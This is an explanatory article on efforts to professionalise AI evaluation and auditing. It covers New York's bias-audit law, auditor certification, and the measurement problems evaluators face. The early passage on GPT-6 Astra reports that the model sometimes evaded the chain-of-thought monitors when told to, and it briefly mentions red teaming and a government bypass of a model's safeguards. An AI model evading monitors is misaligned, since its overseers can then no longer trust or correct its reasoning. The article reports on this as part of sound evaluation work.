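# Professionalising AI Evaluation: Standards, Training and the Relations between Companies and Outside Evaluators

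## What AI evaluators do and what makes an occupation a profession

AI evaluators measure what AI systems can do, how they behave and what harm they may cause, usually so that someone can decide whether and how to use them. They work for AI companies, nonprofits, universities, consultancies and governments. Since the early 2020s, some of them have tried to turn the work into a profession. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines professionalisation as the process by which an occupation acquires professional qualities. This process usually centres on training or certification, and often includes a code of conduct, a membership body and regular checks of competence.

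### A model before release

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had yet made widely available. Before the release, the company had to establish how dangerous Astra could be in a cyberattack. Its internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, include a "Critical" threshold, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* spells out. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

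OpenAI concluded in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. A system card is the document of test results and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI tested whether automated attackers could persuade Astra to give harmful help. It also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra had more control than Sol over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to.

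SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, also tested Astra. It had agreed with OpenAI on five business days of testing but got four, according to its own disclosure, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* recounts. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time available. A voluntary standard for such work puts the time often needed at 20 business days or more.

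SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on the model before Astra, shows more clearly what a team of this kind does day to day. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology questions and supplied an extra version of the model without trained-in refusals. SecureBio ran four sets of difficult exam-style questions and three sets of longer tasks, such as rebuilding a published biological software tool from the paper that describes it. Its own virologists, molecular biologists and bioinformaticians then questioned the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, which evaluators call capability elicitation, but SecureBio kept control of the methods. Once a limited set of customers had the model, SecureBio tested the safeguards separately. Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse over 90%.

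OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections than it had used before, including automated monitoring of everything the model does with tools for outside customers. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described the general pattern to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again until the developer decides about release. Evaluators inside and outside the company supply evidence for the developer's decision.

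### Four kinds of work

People use the word "evaluation" for many activities. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and sorts them into six research traditions, which often developed separately and use the same terms differently. A regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" wants to know whether a system is safe to deploy, while a business that asks for one wants to know whether the system can take over a task. Four kinds of work matter most for what follows.

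A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every system faces the same conditions, so evaluators can attribute a difference in scores to the systems themselves. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above the previous flagship, on SecureBio's World-Class Bio, a set of questions on biology that only a handful of specialists know. But because the tasks are fixed, they can leak into training data once they are public, and developers who test repeatedly against one benchmark may end up improving the score more than the ability it is meant to measure.

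In red teaming, people or automated attackers try to make a system do what it should not, adapting their attacks as they go. A red team looks for the worst case, whereas a benchmark usually yields an average. In one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, for example, the model passed only if it withstood every one of a given number of attacks. A model that resists any single attack 99% of the time would pass a hundred-attack test of this kind only about 37% of the time, if the attacks were independent. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, needed six hours of expert work to find a general way around the safeguards of an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

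An audit of company practice examines the developer directly and the model only indirectly. Groves and colleagues distinguish the technical audit, which measures a system's inputs and outputs for accuracy or bias, from the compliance audit, which checks whether a team has followed the processes it was supposed to. Executives of six AI companies promised the White House in 2026 that they would work with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. An auditor assessing those practices would spend much of the time on documents, interviews and logs.

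Studies of deployed systems look at what happens in use. Burden and colleagues give the examples of testing a self-driving car on public roads and measuring whether a language model makes workers more productive. Such studies are slow, and any harm may already have happened by the time the results are available. Evaluators run them because laboratory results are a poor guide to what happens elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test's settings.

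### What a score measures

Mallen's complaint is partly about construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. The "construct" is the underlying quality, such as arithmetical ability or knowledge of virology. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they infer it from a score, and that inference can be wrong even when the scoring is flawless.

How an evaluator treats refusals can change a model's score. SecureBio found that two models, Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, declined to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests. Their raw scores therefore reflected both what they knew and how willing they were to answer. Suppose a model could answer 80 questions out of 100 but refuses 50 of them, and the refused questions are no harder than the rest. Its raw score, which counts refusals as wrong, is 40%. The score rises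 to 80% if the evaluator excludes refusals and to 90% if the evaluator counts them as correct.

OpenAI used the last of these methods for some of its tests of Astra and described the result as a conservative upper bound. The method suits a company that wants to avoid underestimating a danger, but it is poor for tracking progress because a model that merely refuses more will seem to know more. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, attributes the few large jumps in one group of Astra's scores to this adjustment.

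A model's score on a knowledge benchmark does not measure how well it can run a research project. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human specialist on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, but the SecureBio scientists who worked with it by hand concluded that it still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

### Who tests, and who vouches for the tester

Assessors borrow much of their vocabulary from older inspection trades. Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 practitioners and experts, define the usual terms in a glossary for AI assurance, the wider practice of measuring and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. In first-party assessment, a company examines its own product and corrects its own mistakes. OpenAI assessed Astra this way, and nearly three weeks after the release it revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test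 wrongly. In second-party assessment, the assessor has a contract with the company, for example when an employer hires a consultancy to check its recruitment software for bias. A third-party assessor, such as one appointed by a government, has no contract with the company.

People often use these terms much more loosely. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access close to that of its employees. NPR called this a third-party partnership, though Accenture also has a business relationship in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms. Under the glossary's definition, an assessor under contract to Anthropic is a second party. METR, a prominent evaluation nonprofit, is harder to classify because it says it takes no payment from AI companies but uses their products without paying for all the computing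 power. Groves and colleagues concede that the distinction between second and third parties is unclear in practice, and that people call both kinds of work an "independent audit". From here on, "outside evaluator" means anyone the developer does not employ, whether or not they are paid or under contract, and does not imply that they are independent.

Three further terms concern trust in the assessor. Certification is formal recognition that a person or product meets set criteria, as when an accountant passes the examinations for a protected title. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify; in Britain the United Kingdom Accreditation Service grants it. A certified auditor can work for an unaccredited firm. A standard is an agreed document that sets out rules or specifications. AEF-1, the standard behind the 20-day figure, concerns how evaluators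 do their work. It covers their working conditions and conflicts of interest but does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

### Wilensky's five steps

An occupation needs more than certificates and standards to become a profession. Sociologists have argued for most of a century about what makes a profession, and the best-known answer comes from the American sociologist Harold Wilensky. His *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events. People begin to do some necessary job full time. Those who worry about standards set up training, which eventually moves into universities. Teachers and activists then form an association, which argues about what the work consists of and who is fit to do it. The association seeks legal protection, such as a licence or a reserved title, and finally adopts a formal code of ethics.

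These steps make a usable yardstick, provided that each has something observable attached to it.

| Mark | What it consists of | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time work | People make a living mainly from the task | Posts and organisations devoted to it |
| Training | Newcomers learn a shared body of knowledge | Courses that employers recognise, above all in universities |
| Association | Practitioners govern their own membership | Admission rules and the power to expel |
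| Legal protection | The state reserves a title or a task for qualified people | Licences, registers, laws that require a qualified practitioner |
| Code of ethics | Practitioners accept written duties to clients, colleagues and the public | A text, and some means of enforcing it |

Wilensky would have objected to calling an occupation a profession only because it met the criterion in each row. His article warned against applying the term to every licensed or skilled job. It gave more weight to expertise that practitioners exercise on their own authority and to a service ideal, the commitment to put the interests of those they serve before their own. Data on 490 professors, lawyers and engineers suggested that working in a bureaucracy weakened this ideal more than it threatened autonomy. The data also suggested that practitioners who were guided by their clients were less subject to their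 colleagues' control, which matters for any occupation with few and powerful clients.

An occupation's claim to authority is also weaker if its knowledge is so vague that lay people think they already have it, or so narrow that someone can reduce it to a routine. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, called this the article's most original theme and regretted that readers had neglected it. The strongest claim rests on a mixture of book learning and tacit judgement learned under supervision. Wilensky expected very few occupations to reach the standing of medicine or law, and was astonished at how many association leaders read the article and wrote to ask for help in getting there.

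### Professions as closed markets

A less flattering account took hold in the 1970s. The sociologist Magali Sarfatti Larson argued in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) that professions are projects for controlling a market, and she restated the argument in *Professions Today* (2018). In her account, practitioners in an unregulated trade suffer from competition, which gives them a reason to organise. They sell their own trained skill, which buyers cannot easily judge, so they standardise the training and present its graduates as superior. The market cannot guarantee that claim, and she thinks superior knowledge alone was never enough to defeat less knowledgeable rivals, so practitioners turn to the state for backing. If they succeed, a scarce credential becomes the only way into better-paid work that is sheltered from competition.

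Larson has since criticised the book for treating each profession as a united actor from the start, when organisers had to create that unity. She also faults it for drawing only on England and the United States. In Germany, the state set examinations to improve its own administration, and professions grew up around them, so legal recognition does not require an association to campaign for it.

Both accounts accept that professions have these marks but disagree about their purpose. The code of ethics is the clearest case. On the older view, a profession adopts a code late because the code completes its growth. The monopoly theorists replied that a code serves to keep outsiders out, which is of little use until there is a settled group of insiders. Since both accounts explain why codes come late, the date of a code cannot decide between them, but whom the code protects and whom it disqualifies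 might.

Difficult work does not reliably produce a profession either. *The Postindustrial Limits of Professionalization* examines why high technology has seen little professionalisation even though it demands expertise comparable to that of healthcare. The explanations it reviews include flexible organisations and neoliberal policy.

In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott objects that both camps studied associations, licences and codes, one occupation at a time, and neglected the work itself and the fights over who gets to do it. He calls a profession's hold over a type of work its jurisdiction. A profession develops when a jurisdiction becomes vacant, either because the work is new or because an earlier occupation has lost control of it, and neighbouring occupations compete to take it over. For a new field of inspection, the neighbours might be accountants, security testers,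 management consultants and academic scientists, each with some claim to know how to do the job already.

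## The first attempts to certify algorithm auditors, to 2023

The people who first tried to organise this kind of inspection worked on predictive systems, which score or rank job applicants, prospective tenants or criminal defendants. Many of the early discoveries came from outsiders whom no company had invited. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of Gender Shades, an academic audit which found that commercial face-analysis software worked better for some groups than for others. The US government's own testers measured such gaps in face recognition only after that audit, and found that systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

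Companies also began to hire auditors themselves. In 2020, Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, paid computer scientists from Northeastern University to audit its algorithm. The tool selected men and women, and people from different racial groups, at roughly the same rates, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). But Pymetrics had helped decide what the auditors would ask. HireVue, which sold automated interviews, controlled the scope of its audit by the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and none of its data or models, and anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Raji and colleagues concluded that when a company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope, the audit may be no different in practice from the company inspecting itself.

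### Borrowing from older inspection trades

Raji and colleagues proposed copying the institutions of other industries. They compared 13 audit schemes, covering subjects such as company accounts, nursing homes, organic farms and children's toys. In six of the schemes, the inspected company chooses and pays a private outside auditor. All six require that auditor to hold some official recognition, which Raji and colleagues call accreditation whether it goes to a person or a firm. Every scheme also gives auditors a way to see confidential information. AI auditors often had no such access, and Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising.

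Researchers also studied how auditors in the same trades behave. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. Food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

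Raji and colleagues proposed that a professional body should train and accredit AI auditors, and admit journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. An oversight board would set rules on independence, vet auditors for access to companies' systems and discipline those who broke the rules. A register would hold summaries of audit results. They modelled the board on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting. They preferred accreditation to a state licence, partly because licensing tends to reduce the supply of practitioners and they expected demand to grow.

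The evidence for this plan is stronger for training and independent payment, which the randomised trials support, than for accreditation. The main evidence for accreditation is that other industries use it, which would also be true if it did very little. Studies of licensing mostly found no effect on the quality of accountants or dentists, and the results for teachers were mixed. Raji and colleagues admit that their evidence is selective and that the parts of the plan may work only together, since access may be of little use to an auditor who is not independent.

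### New York City's bias audit

New York City created demand for auditors before anyone had settled who was qualified to be one. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people must commission an audit every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but needs no qualification.

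The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), an interview study that Lara Groves led before *Going pro?*, also analysed the public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups had often asked the city to remove the "substantially assist" test, but industry commenters wanted it to stay, and the city kept it.

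Each audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. Then:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose that 200 men and 120 women apply for a job.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
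|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Women | 120 | 42 | 0.35 | 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70 |

The women's ratio is below 0.80, which US federal agencies generally treat as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met the city's requirement and can keep using the tool, although someone suing under another law may be able to use the ratio as evidence.

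Many tools produce a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, object that the median may have nothing to do with who gets an interview. A tool could put half the men and half the women above the median and still give men nearly all the top scores. An employer that interviewed only the top 5% would then see mostly men, even though the audit reported equal rates for both sexes.

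An inaccurate tool can also pass. The ratio depends on what share of each group advances, not on whether those people can do the job, so software that advanced a random half of every group would score close to 1. The Pymetrics audit had the same limitation, since equal selection rates did not prove that the software chose the best candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a tool that scored answers in German 6 out of 9 for English competency. If the tool made such mistakes equally often for every group, a bias audit would not reveal them.

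### How the law worked in practice

Groves and colleagues invited 42 people who worked with the law and interviewed 17 of them between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some did the calculations and wrote the report, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. Several combined these jobs. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they thought an auditor should not do. Some employers had another of their departments do the audit and called that independent. Two interviewees said that preparing and advising companies paid better than the audit, which happened at most once a year.

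The calculation was easy, but auditors had to get the data from software vendors, on whom the law places no duty. When applicants' race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from names, which the rules forbid. One client assumed an even split of men and women because the national population is split that way. Another interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data that would give "stellar results". In Wilensky's terms, Local Law 144 created demand for the routine part of the work and left auditors, employers and vendors to negotiate the parts that needed judgement.

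Some practitioners tried to fill the gap. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives audit criteria from the text of the law and its authors' experience of testing, arguing that mathematical measures alone miss much of the harm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave open whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

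Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, counted the audit reports and candidate notices that a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the public web pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

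That figure does not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the missing audit is a breach or legitimate. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case could cost much more, so an employer could also save money by not publishing.

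The audits that employers published looked reassuring, because only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Selective publication would produce this pattern, though Wright and colleagues could not prove that it had. Their sample was also weighted towards employers that recruit Cornell graduates.

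Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditing organisations. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier count, since a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the formula, usually because the auditors had chosen different comparison groups. Some audits used invented applicants whose scores came from a random-number function, so the results had no bearing on how the tool treated real people.

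Missing data may matter more than any of this. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if, for each ratio, all the unknown applicants belonged to the group being measured, though they considered this unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

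The city did little to correct such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, and that there were only two complaints in two years. The city's consumer department struggled to spot breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law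 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, has an interest in stricter enforcement, since it produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

### An association and the first certificates

On 7 December 2023, five months after the New York law took effect, a group of auditors and researchers announced the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Its nine founders included Shea Brown and Gemma Galdón-Clavell, who ran the auditing firms BABL AI and Eticas, the former Twitter executive Rumman Chowdhury, and Cathy O'Neil, whose firm ORCAA had audited HireVue. The others were Jenny Brennan, Divij Joshi, Ramak Molavi Vasse'i, Mona Sloane and Jacob Metcalf, a co-author of *Auditing Work*. *BABL AI’s CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association of Algorithmic Auditors* (Werner, 2023) dates the founding to a conference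 in Barcelona in November 2022, while the IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry* puts it in late 2023, after meetings in Barcelona and Brussels.

The association planned a code of conduct, training curricula and, eventually, a certificate. According to IAPP, the association also hoped one day to investigate members who did not follow its standards. Brown told Semafor that everybody was talking about standards, but that auditors also needed to be professionals. One of the association's main principles was that auditors should answer to the public or a regulator and have no financial ties to the companies they examine. This principle was awkward because some of the founders headed firms that depended on clients' fees.

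Larson's theory of professions as closed markets fits part of this story. Galdón-Clavell told IAPP that her firm had to tell some clients that the software they had bought to detect bias did not detect it. A trustworthy credential would help such clients as well as the auditors who held it.

Training developed alongside the association. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, offers a Certified Auditor credential. *ForHumanity Certified Auditor (FHCA)*, a personal web page, describes the version for the European Union's AI Act, in which candidates learn to assess a system's risk, classify it under the Act and set the scope of an audit. BABL AI built a broader course for algorithm auditors and has since added a certificate in AI evaluation. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) lists five subjects: machine learning, risk and impact assessment,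 governance, the statistics of testing for bias and accuracy, and auditing itself. The course covers accuracy even though a New York bias audit doesn't have to include it. The professional certification also involves a capstone project, an examination and a code of conduct.

A small group of people was behind these schemes. Brown teaches the BABL AI course, sits on ForHumanity's board and helped to found the association, according to BABL AI's *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program*. BABL AI also produced 16% of the New York reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. Such overlap is common when an occupation is new, but here a firm that sold audits also certified auditors. The certificates gave their holders no legal advantage in New York, where the law did not require auditors to have one.

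It is unclear whether the association has issued its planned code, curriculum or certificate since 2023. Civic Tech Guide's *International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA)*, an undated directory entry, calls it the only global professional body for algorithm auditors and credits it with establishing standards and methods. In January 2026 BABL AI updated Werner's announcement to say that demand for independent audits had grown and that the company was still involved in discussions about training and certification.

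## The case for shared standards and trained evaluators, 2024 to 2025

New York's auditors knew what the software they audited was for, but general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, have no single use. From 2024 onwards, researchers, companies and consultants argued that testing these models requires shared methods and trained people. They gave four main reasons: nobody can compare the results, people use the same terms for different things, important decisions depend on evaluations, and skilled evaluators are hard to find. Each reason supports some change, but not all of them support creating a profession.

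### Testing a system with no fixed task

Chad Atalla, an applied scientist at Microsoft, contrasts chatbots with an older kind of system, which reports the colour of a traffic light in a picture. An evaluator can check each of the older system's answers against the picture. A chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs and be accurate but also rude and useless, and nobody knows in advance what users will ask for. In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*, which began in June 2025, Atalla points out that anyone who says a system has "human-level reasoning" must first decide what that means, and that two evaluators may decide differently.

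The right test also depends on where a company uses the model. Rumman Chowdhury, a founder of the algorithm auditors' association, now runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. She gives an example in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a 2026 essay from Fathom, which promotes independent assessment of AI. A client in the car industry worried that an AI assistant would distract drivers. No benchmark covered this, so Chowdhury's team had to invent a test. The product would need different tests if the client sold it to people under 18.

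Even on a fixed set of questions, the score depends on how the evaluator runs the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) lists faults that change results without producing an error message. Developers train many models to use a particular conversation format, which separates the system's instructions from the user's words. If an evaluator sends plain text instead, the model may fail because of the format. Answers also vary with "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and sometimes with the type of chip. When a question is too long, some software cuts off the end without warning, and the evaluator marks the model wrong on a question it received only in part.

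Agents, which carry out many steps and use tools, create a further problem because a single success rate can look good or bad depending on the use. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. Over k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance that every attempt succeeds = p^k

El Filali and Bedar give the example of an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. Over three attempts, it has a 97.3% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34.3% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure is the relevant one for a programmer who can pick the best of three drafts, and the second for an airline that lets the agent deal with customers unsupervised. Both figures are wrong if the attempts affect one another, for example because the agent finds files left over from an earlier trial.

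### Why results are hard to compare

Shea Brown, whose firm BABL AI sells audits and certificates, told Fathom that if every firm makes up its own test, nobody can easily compare their numbers. The faults that El Filali and Bedar list create the same difficulty even when two teams run the same benchmark. Shared rules on which settings to use and report would help a great deal. El Filali and Bedar rely mainly on practitioners' guides and ran no experiments, so their list shows what can go wrong but not how often these faults change which model comes first.

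Shared rules would not be enough by themselves. The New York auditors all had the same formula, and many of their audits still contained impossible ratios. Identical conditions can also mislead, since a question format that suits one model may handicap another. Evaluators then have to choose between using one format for every model and using the format each model was built for. Standards can require them to state their choice, but noticing that a surprisingly low score comes from the format takes practice. This is a better argument for training than for standards.

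### Six traditions with one vocabulary

The most detailed evidence that evaluators misunderstand one another comes from the survey by Burden and colleagues. They picked papers for variety, mostly from the previous five years, and added some older ones that evaluators still use. They labelled each paper on eleven dimensions. Three concerned its goals, such as whether it reported an average or a worst case. Five concerned its methods, such as whether the tasks were fixed or changed in response to the system's answers. The last three covered who did the evaluation, why, and in which discipline. When the researchers plotted papers with similar labels close together, the papers formed clusters that matched the six traditions they describe.

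| Tradition | Main aim | Typical method | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems | Fixed tasks with known answers, average scores | 72 |
| Evals | Give assurance about safety, or explain unsafe behaviour | Attacks by people or machines, worst cases, human judgement | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | Measure an underlying ability | Tasks from cognitive science and a mathematical model of the ability | 15 |
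| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | Small purpose-built experiments | 18 |
| Real-world impact | Find out what changes when people use a system | Trials with human participants | 4 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Set limits on how badly a system can fail | Formal definitions, extreme cases | 10 |

Three researchers could study how the same model does mathematics and learn different things. A benchmark researcher would report the percentage of questions it got right. One in the construct-oriented tradition would use those answers to estimate an ability that should also predict how the model does on other questions. An exploratory researcher might test whether the model still succeeds when a problem is reversed. Burden and colleagues cite a well-known exploratory experiment, which found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A".

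The confusion extends to legislation. The European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring whether a model is capable enough to fall under stricter rules and for finding the risks of a model that already falls under them. A tool that does the first job well may be poor for the second.

Burden and colleagues also argue that the traditions have become insular. The counts in the table add up to 132, so at most seven of the 125 or more papers belong to more than one tradition. Leading developers often use benchmarks and evals together, but other combinations are uncommon. Researchers in the evals and exploratory traditions study almost only language models, while the formal methods in the last row are mostly used for self-driving cars and other systems that act in an environment.

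This evidence is weaker than it looks. The clusters show that the groups use different methods, but Burden and colleagues defined the groups largely by their methods. The clusters don't show whether researchers read one another's work, and counting citations across the traditions would be a more direct test. The team also chose the papers itself, and it admits that benchmarking may be overrepresented and that other raters might label some papers differently. The survey is stronger evidence that people use the same words for different things.

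A glossary would be an easy way to clear up some of the confusion over terms, and it would not require licensing evaluators. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that "AI audit" might mean a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes, and that evaluators rarely describe clearly what they are evaluating. But a glossary cannot settle what counts as reasoning or as a stereotype, because people disagree about the ideas themselves.

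### From a concept to a score

Like AI evaluators, social scientists have for decades had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), Wallach, Desai and colleagues proposed that AI evaluators borrow social scientists' methods, and they developed the argument at length in *Position* (2025). Their framework, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels: the broad concept with all its meanings, an explicit definition, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements.

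The main example is text that demeans social groups. At the first level, the phrase covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. The evaluators narrow it by choosing some groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and a definition based on dehumanising or offensive associations. Instances are still hard to count from that definition, so the evaluators use specific patterns from research in linguistics and social psychology, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Each pattern becomes an "indicator", a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in one output. An output's score is the sum of its indicators, so one that twice compares a group to animals and once to a disease would score 3.

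Before measuring anything, the evaluators have to decide who will count the patterns in the system's outputs. Sociolinguists are good at spotting them, members of the targeted groups know what it is like to be the target, and paid online workers are cheaper but may need more training. Whoever they choose will need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot to find out where the people counting disagree. The evaluators also need a sample of outputs, and how they draw it determines which uses of the system the final score describes.

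They then check the result. An abstract concept has no answer key, so Wallach and colleagues recommend seven kinds of check, each providing a different sort of evidence.

| Kind of validity | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Does it cover the important parts of the concept? | Critics point out that calling disabled people "inspirational" can demean them |
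| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the concept? | The scores resemble those from software trained to find the same patterns |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The scores do more than pick out hostile or negative text |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know? | Demeaning text turns out to be a common source of user complaints |
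| Predictive | Does it predict related facts outside the measure? | High scores tend to follow requests that mention the groups |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A filter based on the scores blocks advice that members of the groups wanted |

Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers usually jump from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, start from broad definitions and rely on online workers to apply them. These workers may disagree about whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Tests of whether a model repeats its training data have a similar gap, because somebody must decide whether a match of 30 word-fragments is enough or 50 are needed. That choice can have legal consequences, since such tests matter in copyright disputes.

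This is the strongest argument for trained evaluators, because it identifies skills that a course could teach: defining a concept, writing guidelines, drawing a sample and looking for evidence against one's own measure. It also fits Wilensky's view that the most secure expertise combines book learning with judgement. But Wallach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, offer an argument and examples, not an experiment in which evaluations built this way predicted a system's behaviour better than ordinary ones. They also concede that there is no definitive answer to when a measure is valid enough.

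Their proposal is also hard to reconcile with a closed profession. They recommend writing the definition down separately partly so that users, policymakers and members of the affected groups can argue about it without understanding the software. Evaluators who took this advice would open part of their work to people without credentials.

### High stakes and the experience of eight other fields

Governments and companies already base important decisions on evaluations. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. El Filali and Bedar note that the Act offers little guidance on what those protocols should contain, so developers have to work that out themselves. Companies can also use evaluation results to decide whether to sell a system or how much it may do without supervision.

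High stakes make a bad evaluation more harmful, but they do not show that standards or credentials would make it better. Older fields have more experience with such measures. In December 2024 Microsoft brought together experts on civil aviation, cybersecurity, banking, genome editing, medical devices, nanotechnology, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) draws lessons from their eight case studies. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it has an interest in how strict any testing rules are.

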